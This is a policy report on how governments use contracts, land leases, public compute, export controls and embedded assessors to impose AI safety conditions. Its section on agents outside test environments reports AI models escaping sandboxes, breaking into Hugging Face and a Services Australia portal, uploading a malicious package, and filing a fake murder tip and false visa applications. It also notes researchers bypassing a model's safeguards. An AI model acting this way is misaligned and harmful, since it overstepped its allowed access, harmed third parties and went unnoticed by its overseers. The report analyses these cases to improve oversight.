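Civilian agencies learned how hard it was to switch vendors when the president ordered them to stop using Anthropic's products during the Pentagon dispute. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that the departments of the Treasury, State, and Health and Human Services (HHS) confirmed they were complying. GSA removed Anthropic from its main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts.

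HHS turned off its employees' Claude accounts in early March and told them to move their work to its other approved AI tools, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. ChatGPT and Gemini were still available. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, began moving Elsa, its internal AI platform, from Claude to Gemini.

An FDA employee told NOTUS that the agency had spent a year teaching its reviewers to write prompts, and that the change would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". The employee considered Gemini a poor substitute for Claude in analyzing scientific studies. This is one anonymous person's opinion in the first days of the change, so it may exaggerate the loss, but a buyer can easily overlook this kind of loss. Oakland could not replace its operator because the cable was in the ground. HHS already had two other suppliers and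 could turn Claude off in a day, but it could not transfer its employees' skill with Claude to another product as quickly.

Tillipman calls this behavioral lock-in, and thinks it matters more in these deals than technical dependence on one supplier. It also gives employees a reason to get around a ban. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organization had not approved. Some employees might therefore keep using an unsafe model after their agency drops it, without any of the contract's protections.

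After a court suspended the president's order, Claude returned to civilian agencies. On October 19 HHS gave notice that it intended to award Anthropic a contract without competitive bidding, to keep Claude running until it could hold a competition. According to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026), HHS said only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summarizing and data analysis.

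Other chatbots do all of these things, and in March HHS had told its employees to use them. The argument works only because HHS defined its need as the "continuity of the existing Claude deployment", which no other company can supply. Tillipman told FedScoop that this was a questionable reason to avoid competition and looked like an admission that HHS depended on Claude. HHS did not respond to FedScoop's questions.

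A short extension is a reasonable way to avoid interrupting people's work, and HHS plans to follow it with a competition that could have several winners. That competition will better test Williamson's prediction that the current supplier has an advantage at renewal. If several developers win, employees can learn more than one product and HHS can move work between them, which would make its threat to leave a developer more believable. For now, HHS seems unlikely to switch developers over a late safety notice, having avoided a competition because switching was inconvenient.

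### GSA's clause, from draft to final text

The main safety conditions for civilian purchases are in GSA's clause 552.239-7001, which went through three versions in 2026. The first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), was a draft that contracting officers would have had to include in every GSA contract for AI. According to Holland & Knight's March summary (2026), the draft let the government use a system for any lawful purpose and barred the contractor from using government data to improve a model for anyone else. It also barred the contractor from refusing requests because of its discretionary policies, although the contractor would not have to retrain the model.

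The ban on refusals resembled what the Pentagon wanted. *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (Tillipman, 2026) objects mainly that the draft did not distinguish between reasons for refusing. A developer may block some medical questions to protect its reputation, or because it knows the model gets the answers wrong. Removing the second kind of block would make it harder to meet the draft's separate requirement that answers be truthful. The ban also covered systems such as image recognition, where limits may be part of the safety engineering.

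Tillipman also objected that the draft held contractors responsible for models they didn't make. If a small company sold agencies a document-analysis tool built on Claude, it would be responsible for Anthropic's compliance, even though it might have only an ordinary commercial agreement with Anthropic and no way to check. It could also face triple damages under the False Claims Act. The draft's best defense, which Tillipman acknowledges, is that most agencies lack the staff to negotiate these protections themselves and so need strong default terms, but she would rather give them the staff.

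GSA (2026) published a revised draft on June 17 that covered large language models instead of all AI and concentrated on protecting data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions to industry. Contractors would no longer have to hand over trade secrets in their documentation, their liability for decommissioning costs would be capped, and they would get written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government ended a contract for cause. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed a narrower license and the replacement of the draft's ban on foreign AI with risk-based screening.

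GSA received more than 75 comments on the revision. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the common complaint was that the clause put duties on the wrong company. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, objected to being responsible for models it does not control. Nvidia objected on behalf of developers that publish their models for anyone to download, because these developers may never see government data or have any relationship with the government.

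The final text, which took effect on October 19, addresses much of this. A contractor has to pass the clause down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and must use "best efforts" when checking them. Companies that provide hosting or technical support may see government data only as far as their work requires. The rules on foreign control do not cover fully open models, whose code and training data are public, but they do cover models for which only the weights (the numbers learned in training) are public.

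Some changes favored the government. In June it could suspend a model until the contractor had fixed its performance, and now it can suspend one at any time. The clause also overrides a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service. GSA adopted a definition close to one Tillipman had proposed at a public hearing. It protects records that together reveal how the government works, even if no single record does.

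This process closely resembles rulemaking. GSA published drafts, held a hearing, took two rounds of comments and issued the text as a temporary deviation from its acquisition rules, with formal rulemaking to follow. That fits the prediction that a public body that starts with a contract will end up building something like regulation. It also weakens the claim that purchasing avoids the need for new legal authority. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause, arguing in part that GSA has no power of its own to make a governmentwide rule. GSA went ahead, but a company could raise the same argument in court.

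The clause is also limited because it belongs to GSA's rules. An agency that signs its own contract with a developer, as HHS proposed to do with Anthropic, may not have to include it. Companies warned in their comments that they might sell to the government through other channels if the terms were too demanding.

### What the clause does about severe harm

GSA designed the final clause mainly to protect the government's data. It allows the government to run automated safety assessments but does not require any agency to do so. Will's detailed account of the final text includes no requirement to test whether a model would help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers.

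The duty to report weakened guardrails comes closest. It covers any "material change that materially increases" bias, reduces guardrails or makes the model less accurate, so the contractor judges whether the change and its effect are both important. The agency may also have no record of how well the safeguards worked at the start. It could learn within seven days that a safeguard had weakened without ever having known how many attacks it stopped.

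The contractor does most of the checking under the clause:

| Condition | Who checks | What can happen on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Protect government data, including when subcontractors handle it | The contractor, using subcontractors' signed statements and its own records | The contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours, and the government can suspend use |
| Report changes that weaken guardrails, increase bias or reduce accuracy | The contractor, though the government may run its own tests | The government can suspend use or end the contract |
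| Make reasonable efforts to give factual, objective answers | The government, through tests and documents it requests | The government can suspend use or end the contract |

For an agency that pays Google $0.47, the 25% cap on decommissioning costs would be about 12 cents if the clause applied to its order. Withholding payment would be equally pointless. Orders at the new usage-based prices will be larger, so the cap will be higher, but still small compared with what a developer earns elsewhere.

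Suspension is the more serious penalty because a developer that charges for use loses revenue immediately. But the agency also loses the tool, as HHS employees experienced under the March ban. An agency can threaten suspension without much disruption to its own work only if it has another model ready.

### Rules on "unbiased AI"

The White House's guidance on buying AI includes two 2025 budget-office memos that encourage agencies to adopt AI quickly and favor American products. A third memo, M-26-04, carries out a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles".

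GSA's March draft put these principles into the contract. Contractors had to supply a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favor "ideological dogmas", and the draft gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. The government could test for compliance without revealing its methods. Tillipman accepted that agencies should be able to demand accuracy and check for bias, but objected that the administration would judge neutrality after making its own political views clear in the title of the order.

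By October GSA had dropped the list of principles and most mentions of the term. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Tillipman welcomes the change and says it shows how unworkable the requirement was. But contractors must still provide documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request, and the government can still test for ideological content. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the new wording left less room for political misuse, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

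Baker Botts, a law firm, noted that the budget office had called compliance with the ideological neutrality condition "material to contract eligibility and payment". That wording could bring a false statement about compliance under the False Claims Act. A court would find it hard to decide whether a model was ideologically neutral, and much easier to decide whether a developer had run a promised safety test. Yet the government has attached its strongest language to neutrality and has not required such tests.

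### California's certification order

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed order N-5-26 on March 30, 2026. It gave state agencies until July 28 to introduce certification requirements for companies that want state AI contracts. According to Bloomberg Government, the certifications must address illegal content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent; harmful bias; and violations of civil rights, such as unlawful surveillance or discrimination.

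These conditions protect people outside the contract, such as those whose faces appear in fake intimate images, more directly than GSA's clause does. But a developer that refuses to certify loses only its contracts with the state of California, so Bloomberg Government's commentary overstates the order's reach when it says the order controls access to the world's fourth-largest economy.

The commentary was published in April, before agencies had written the standards, so its claim that the order had given AI guardrails "teeth" was a prediction. It is unclear what companies have had to certify since July, or whether anyone else checks their certifications. As with the defense contractors' cybersecurity scores, a signed statement makes it easier to punish a company for lying only if the state can discover the lie.

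The order's penalties are also unfinished. It asks a state agency to recommend changes that would let California bar companies found by a court to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. A court is more neutral than a purchasing officer, and a company would have a fair chance to defend itself. But someone would first have to sue and win, which can take years, and by then the company might have replaced the model several times.

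The order also directs the state's chief information security officer to review federal supply chain designations, such as the Pentagon's against Anthropic, and to disregard any that are improper. A developer could thus lose a federal customer for limiting surveillance but keep a state customer that wants such a limit. If other states followed, developers would face less pressure to drop these limits for all customers. They might also sell each government a version with the limits it prefers. Each government's conditions would then protect people only from that government's own use of AI.

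## Computing power and public land awarded by competition

A condition on the computing power used to train a model could protect everyone who encounters the model later, whereas a condition in a purchase contract mostly protects the government's own use of it. Developers need computing power throughout training and again whenever they run or update a model, so a public body that supplies it can check on them repeatedly and cut them off. Computing power therefore looks like a better prize than a purchase contract, provided that developers need the public body's help to get it.

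In January 2025 the US government planned to award federal land by competition, with conditions on AI models. Within six months it had dropped the conditions but kept the competition.

### The plan of January 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. It directed the departments of Defense and Energy to each find at least three sites, if possible, and lease them by competition to companies that would build data centers capable of training frontier models. The departments were to pick winners by the end of June 2025, and the data centers were to run at full capacity by the end of 2027. The winners had to cover all costs and pay fair market value for the land, so the prize was a suitable site and faster permits.

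Applicants had to describe the training they planned to do and their proposed security measures. The departments would consider at least 16 factors in choosing among applicants. One was "safety and security measures, including cybersecurity measures", along with the applicant's ability to carry them out. The others included financing, labor standards, water use and the effect on competition among AI companies. The order gave the factors no weights, so a strong safety plan might have decided the competition or counted for very little.

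The order did more for safety through its lease terms, which would have bound every winner. Tenants had to follow federal cyber and physical security standards, including for protecting model weights. They had to report who was investing in the site and the models there, and take part in recurring assessments of the models' implications for national security. They also had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, then the federal government's AI testing body, to allow research on and evaluations of the models.

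The duty to allow evaluations covered any model that a company developed, modified, ran or stored there, including models it never sold to the government. This was much broader than GSA's clause or the Pentagon's agreements. But the order set no test that a model had to pass, and it did not let the institute stop training runs or block releases. Memorandums of understanding are also usually hard to enforce. The order was firmer about hardware, requiring the Defense Department to write regulations within a year to protect the computers, with penalties, and to review the regulations at least annually. The Energy Department would impose much the same rules on its own sites.

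The order also allowed one company to own a data center and another to use it, but the duty to sign the memorandum fell on whoever owned or operated the building. If an investment company owned the building, its signature would not have given the institute access to a customer's model. For that, the lease would have had to require the owner to impose the duty on its customers.

Even so, this was the most serious US attempt to attach AI safety conditions to a competitive award. It would have used bidding to choose the tenants and relied on federal standards, evaluations and regulations to oversee their safety.

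### What replaced it

The Energy Department did not invite bids by the order's March deadline. In April it asked companies for ideas about using its land, still hoping construction would start by the end of the year, according to the department's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025).

On July 23 President Trump revoked Biden's order and issued his own. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) says the old order would have burdened data centers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The revocation also removed the conditions on model evaluations and the protection of model weights, which that document does not mention. The new order offers loans, grants, tax incentives and other financial support to data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and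 tells agencies to simplify environmental reviews. A day later the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) named four sites for development, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

The Energy Department had not yet signed any leases under Biden's order, so no tenant had to keep its conditions. The terms of a signed lease would probably have outlived the order, because a president cannot cancel them just by revoking the policy behind them. This durability is an advantage of putting safety conditions in contracts, but it is fragile, since a new administration could offer to remove the conditions and few tenants would refuse.

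### What the Energy Department scored

The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) invited bids for about 245 acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The department was leasing out land and buying nothing, so the federal procurement rules did not apply. Its terms differ from those in Biden's order:

| | Biden's order, January 2025 | Oak Ridge request, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
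| Who could apply | Private companies, with at least one award for a group of smaller firms if a qualified group applied | Companies organized in the US, with majority domestic ownership and control |
| What counted | At least 16 considerations without weights | Payment to the government and financial strength most; the project plan, including security, least |
| Testing of AI models | A memorandum with the AI Safety Institute | Not a scoring factor |
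| Security | Federal standards, including for model weights | A security plan, with reviews throughout the lease |
| Sharing computing power | Plans to offer spare capacity to startups and small firms | Optional offers of computing time to the department |
| Breach of security terms | Penalties in regulations still to be written | Extra requirements or loss of the lease |

The security plan was one of 17 parts of the project plan, which also covered topics such as water, utilities and jobs. The safety records the department requested from bidders were statistics on worker injuries. Promising outside testing of every model trained at Oak Ridge would have improved a bidder's ranking little or not at all, while offering a higher rent would have improved it a great deal.

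In Idaho, the department gave favorable consideration to bidders who combined a data center with new nuclear power, according to Holland & Knight's *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (2025). It could have scored AI safety the same way, although officials would have found a promise about models harder to judge than a plan for a reactor.

The Oak Ridge terms include continuing oversight of some risks. The department can enter the property at reasonable times, review its security throughout the lease, and demand new protective measures when it finds a problem. Tenants must report changes in foreign ownership or control within 15 business days. If the department cannot reduce a serious risk enough, it can end the lease, and a tenant cannot appeal its decisions about foreign influence. These powers are close to a regulator's, but the department designed them to keep out spies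 and saboteurs. Its reviews might not catch a model that would help users attack a hospital.

The department would rank the bids and then negotiate the leases, aiming to finish within 90 days of the deadline for proposals. It could drop a company if negotiations went badly, so some competitive pressure remained. But bidders competed mainly on rent and finance, and any condition on models would have come up only after the department had narrowed the list of bidders. Oakland made a similar mistake with its extended cable service.

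The outcome of the Oak Ridge competition is unclear. An undated summary, GovDash's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure and Energy Generation on DOE Land*, reports that the Energy Department paused all its solicitations of this kind for an internal review. At least two of the others went ahead. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, chose Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina (NNSA 2026). The choice was not a final award. The plan is for a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of its own power, first from gas and later from nuclear reactors. Nine days after choosing Amentum, the department announced that Brookfield would develop the Paducah site in Kentucky.

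Amentum is an engineering and government services contractor, and neither it nor Brookfield trains frontier models. The department could still set conditions for companies that do, because the Oak Ridge terms forbid subleases without its written approval, which it can refuse for "any justifiable reason". If an AI developer wanted to sublease a building, the department could make outside testing a condition of approval. This would probably not work if the developer only bought computing time from the tenant, as cloud customers do.

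### Eviction from a finished data center

The government's bargaining position is strongest before it signs the lease, when it can choose another bidder or cancel the competition. It remains fairly strong during the development period, which the department expects to last 6 to 18 months, because the tenant is still arranging permits and finance and has built nothing. Construction takes another year or two, followed by at least ten years of operation. By that time, either side could use the other's dependence on the project to demand better terms.

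On paper, the government is better protected than Oakland, which could take over its cable network only by buying it. When a lease at Oak Ridge ends, the department can make the tenant clear the site at the tenant's expense, or it can keep the buildings without paying for them. The tenant must also provide a bond to cover the cost of clearing the land, although on one of the two areas the bond is not due until near the end of the lease.

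Such strong rights can be hard to use. The Department of Energy expects Paducah to bring about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. Closing a $100 billion campus would end the permanent jobs, interrupt service to customers who had done nothing wrong, and leave officials to explain why they had chosen the tenant. A developer that broke a promise about testing could move its work to another data center, while the landlord would bear most of the loss for a failure it may not have known about.

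Government loans would make eviction even less attractive. Bidders at Oak Ridge could apply separately to the department for loans covering up to 80% of a project's eligible costs, with up to 30 years to repay. If the department lent $8 billion toward a $10 billion project, closing the project would put the department's own money at risk. As a lender, the department would get regular information about the borrower and monitor the loan until it was repaid, but mainly to make sure that the project earned enough to repay it.

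Investors worry that a later administration will threaten eviction to extract new concessions, so they are likely to insist on narrow grounds for termination before they spend billions of dollars. The Oak Ridge request left those grounds to the final lease, and the law firm Perkins Coie questioned in *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* whether developers would find the lease terms commercially acceptable. If the government accepts such narrow grounds to attract investment, it loses its strongest means of enforcing safety promises.

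Smaller penalties would be more believable because the department could impose them without shutting the site. A lease could set a charge for each day that a required test is late, or let the department stop the developer from installing new chips until it passes an inspection. Both measures would need inspectors who understood the developer's work.

### Hours on a public supercomputer

A public body that runs its own supercomputer can stop a user's work at once and give the computing hours to another applicant the same day. The user has usually built nothing on the site, so neither side depends much on the other. This avoids most of the hold-up that makes eviction from public land so difficult.

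However, the threat weakens as the user spends its allocation. Suppose a startup wins computing time worth $10 million, to use evenly over ten months, and could save $4 million by skipping the safety tests it promised. If the operator were certain to catch it and cut it off, the startup would risk losing $10 million at the beginning but only $4 million after six months, when the threat would stop working. If the operator had a 50% chance of catching it, the remaining time would have to be worth more than $8 million to deter it, so the threat would last only two months. By the end, the startup would have a trained model that it could copy and take elsewhere.

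The operator can fix some of this by releasing the computing time in stages. It could hold back each block until the startup had completed the tests due by then, and run its own tests on the model before releasing the last block. It would still lose its influence when the work finished, unless the startup expected to apply again.

Existing public programs mostly award computing time to support research, not to secure safety commitments. The US National AI Research Resource, led by the National Science Foundation, began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers in the US access to computers, data and models, and its early calls favored research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In the UK, academics and smaller companies can apply for time on public machines such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, and the government promised its own AI safety testers priority access. In both countries,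 safety can help an applicant, but chiefly as a research topic. An applicant can propose an excellent project on detecting deception in language models without promising anything about how it will release a model of its own.

The European Union's planned AI gigafactories are closer to the US land leases. Each would be a computing center with around 100,000 advanced chips, built by a group of companies and public bodies with private and public money. As at Paducah, the group that wins the award need not be the company that trains the models. The EU depends less on the award for safety, because its AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they use a public computer. A gigafactory could set stricter terms for its customers, but a developer that went elsewhere to avoid them would still have to obey the law.

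### How much developers need the prize

The leading developers have little use for the public machines. Isambard-AI, the UK's largest AI supercomputer when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 specialized chips. In the same year xAI had about 200,000 at its site in Memphis, Tennessee, roughly 37 times as many, though the chips are not identical and the comparison is only approximate. Several leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, joined the American pilot as contributors. A government would therefore have little leverage over these companies if it threatened to withdraw computing time.

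A university or a startup, by contrast, might not be able to train a model at all without public help, so conditions on public computing time could influence it strongly. People who work there might also carry good habits into larger companies later. But these groups do not train the most capable models, so the conditions would not substitute for regulating frontier AI.

Federal land gives the government more influence, because large sites with enough electricity are scarce. The Savannah River and Paducah plans add up to 2.8 gigawatts of computing, more than a quarter of the 10-gigawatt goal that OpenAI set for its Stargate project in 2025. A developer could struggle to replace that much capacity quickly, though it can still look for private land, and states and other countries also want data centers.

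A company will accept conditions on a federal site only if they cost no more than the site's advantage over its next best choice. Suppose opening a data center six months sooner on a federal site is worth $500 million to a company. The government can ask for rent, jobs, clean power and safety measures that together cost up to $500 million. If it asks for more, the company will build elsewhere. Competition between bidders helps the government collect most of this value, but officials decide how much of it comes as rent and how much as safety measures or other benefits. At Oak Ridge, the Energy Department gave the most weight to payment and financial strength. A bidder that spent $100 million on safeguards would have had $100 million less to offer in rent, and would have ranked lower.

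## Risks and stages of AI development that purchase contracts do not reach

A purchase contract normally takes effect when a developer supplies something to its customer. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers before that point, while the companies were still testing them or using them internally. Some of the models had not been sold to anyone, and the people affected had usually not agreed to any contract.

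### Agents outside their test environments

In July OpenAI tested how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, held the answers to the test, and they broke into its systems with stolen credentials. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or break into another company's systems.

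Hugging Face detected the intrusion and began containing it before it knew who was responsible. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which relies on people familiar with the investigation, reports that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had heard about it.

OpenAI then searched its records of earlier runs and found another break-in. In June, an internal agent without the usual safeguards had been researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the Medicare health program. It took public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records.

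OpenAI reported the breach in an email to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. It later said it had wanted to finish investigating first but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on OpenAI's account and press reports.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its own models had broken into real systems during testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left a test environment connected to the internet. The models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, and Anthropic had told them in the test instructions that they were in a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million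 transcripts* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of software, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

The mistaken instructions only partly explain this behavior. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that it was more likely to cause real harm.

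Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some of them on US government websites. Claude exploited a flaw in a university's server and got into a state agency's database without paying the fee. It also submitted forms it should have left alone. According to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), which quotes the report at length, Claude's instructions in one test ruled out logging in and entering personal data but did not mention forms. Claude told the Philadelphia police that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam.

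Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) write in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that an Anthropic model sent the State Department 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic considers the cases in its October report to have had minimal real-world impact.

| Incident | Who noticed first | When the affected organization learned |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July | Hugging Face | It detected the intrusion itself |
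| Medicare portal, June 19 | OpenAI, by August 12 | OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach |
| Visa applications, one in May and 19 in August | Anthropic, in late September | Anthropic told the State Department on October 8 |
| Philadelphia police tip, July | Anthropic | About two months later |

### Why a purchase contract would have missed them

No published government purchase terms would clearly have covered these events. The GSA clause came too late, and it does not cover a developer's own test runs. If an Australian department was paying for ChatGPT at the time, its contract would normally have covered the service its staff used, not an experimental agent that OpenAI was running for itself.

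The visa applications are a harder case because the US government was both Anthropic's customer and the target. But the GSA clause would not clearly cover a false application on a public website, so its 72-hour reporting duty might not apply.

An agency could write a broader contract. Spencer Fane advises companies that buy AI to require vendors to notify them within a set time when a model escapes from a sandbox or acts on its own. The agency's contract could require the same notice and also require the developer to tell the victims. This would be an improvement and need not cost much, but it would bind only developers that wanted to sell to that government.

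Notice deadlines also usually start when the company discovers the problem. If OpenAI had owed Australia notice within 72 hours of logging the Medicare breach on August 12, Services Australia would have heard within 57 days of the break-in instead of after 83. For the first 54 days, nobody at OpenAI had noticed what the agent had done. Shortening that period requires somebody to monitor test runs as they happen, and buyers of finished products rarely have the right of access to do so.

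Government agencies can be slow too. Services Australia did not see OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours and took until September 15 to confirm the vulnerability. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach for nine days.

### Laws that do not depend on a sale

The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not a government buys it. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict a model's sale or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. That would matter far more to a developer than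 the decommissioning charge in the GSA clause.

The Commission has little experience of using these powers. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month. The companies may have a good defense, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That argument is strongest for OpenAI's unreleased prototype and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to approved customers. If the defense succeeds, the EU's powers will apply from roughly the same stage as a purchase contract, although they will still protect people other than the buyer.

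California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days of discovering them. They must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, a stage of development that the GSA clause does not cover. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

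The law would probably not have required a report on the Medicare breach, however, because legislators wrote it for disasters and the breach exposed no patient records. As enacted, the law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if the loss of control causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if the behavior shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

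New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Congress could override both states. A Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill in June that would block state laws on frontier AI safety for three years. In return, it would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish reports on their models and have outsiders verify them.

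### The June order and the federal testing center

At the federal level, testing before release is voluntary. Under President Trump's June 2 order on early government access to models, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. Tillipman points out that outsiders cannot see the threshold or check how the agency applies it. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with each model, but the White House cut this to 30 after the industry objected. Officials had until August 1 to develop the test and a framework for access. Spencer Fane found at the end of August that the deadline had passed without public confirmation of either.

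The administration announced a second order and an agreement with developers on September 29. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president stressed a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Ten days later, after Anthropic's latest disclosure, the White House's AI task force said in a statement that did not mention penalties that reporting incidents was "not optional" for any AI company. Curi and colleagues read the statement as a turn away from voluntary rules, but a company that ignored it would not clearly be breaking a law.

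The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the government's testing center, is the nearest thing the US has to a technical regulator for frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and its current name uses "super intelligence" because that is what the administration calls AI. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models before and after release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them by May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. Developers did not have to win a contract or promise more than their rivals to take part.

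The center shows how weak a public overseer can be. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its assessments, and former officials say the government asked the center's staff to report informally to the White House.

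In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Critics worry that officials could alter or bury findings to please the industry, while supporters think the center might gain influence and money. The center has continued its technical work. In November it published draft guidance on measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model improves what people can do. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February.

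These weaknesses count against relying on purchasing as well as regulation, because an agency that scored bidders on safety would need the same small group of experts as a regulator. In March the center agreed to help GSA evaluate models for USAi, the platform on which federal agencies try out AI tools.

### Export controls as an emergency brake

The US government used export law for its strongest action on a model's safety in 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to share its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it shut down both models for everyone.

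Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Almost 20 days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls in exchange for Anthropic's commitments to give the government access to frontier models before release, report malicious activity, share ways around its safeguards, and set aside computing power for joint research. Anthropic also added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time.

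In under three weeks, the government obtained more from Anthropic than any published purchase contract provides, and the new filter protected people who had never dealt with an agency. Lutnick's letter also lets the department reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments. That threat is believable because the department has already shut the models down once and other people bore most of the burden.

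But the procedure was poor. The letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls "should circumstances change", and Anthropic's customers lost access without notice or a chance to object. In August five senators asked the administration what standards it applied and how a company could challenge a restriction. The commitments also bind only Anthropic. Spencer Fane calls them bilateral, so they closely resemble the negotiated terms that Tillipman criticizes in the Pentagon's contracts, except that these were negotiated under the threat of criminal penalties.

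Export law is also an awkward tool for this purpose because it controls who receives a technology, not whether the technology is safe. A developer that could verify its users' nationality might have cut off foreigners and kept selling the same model to Americans, including any who wanted to attack a hospital.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Two developers have let outsiders supervise work that neither a buyer nor a regulator normally sees. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company on agreed subjects. They can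 publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Assessors with this kind of access might have noticed the Medicare breach in less than 54 days if the agreed scope of their work included records of test runs. The arrangement therefore addresses detection, the part of the problem that contracts handle worst. But it is too new to have a track record, and comparing it to bank examination overstates the assessors' power. A bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, and their agency can order changes and impose penalties. METR can only report its findings, and the company decides how to respond.

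A government could strengthen this arrangement by refusing to buy from any developer without embedded assessors. That is probably as far into a developer's work as a purchase condition could reach. It would be a minimum requirement for all bidders, and someone would still have to decide which assessors were competent and independent.

### How purchasing terms spread to other companies

Tillipman uses Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act as a model for purchasing rules that affect more than the government's own suppliers. It requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Companies found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to maintain a separate version for the government, and other customers started asking for the same documentation, so the rule also changed products that the government never bought.

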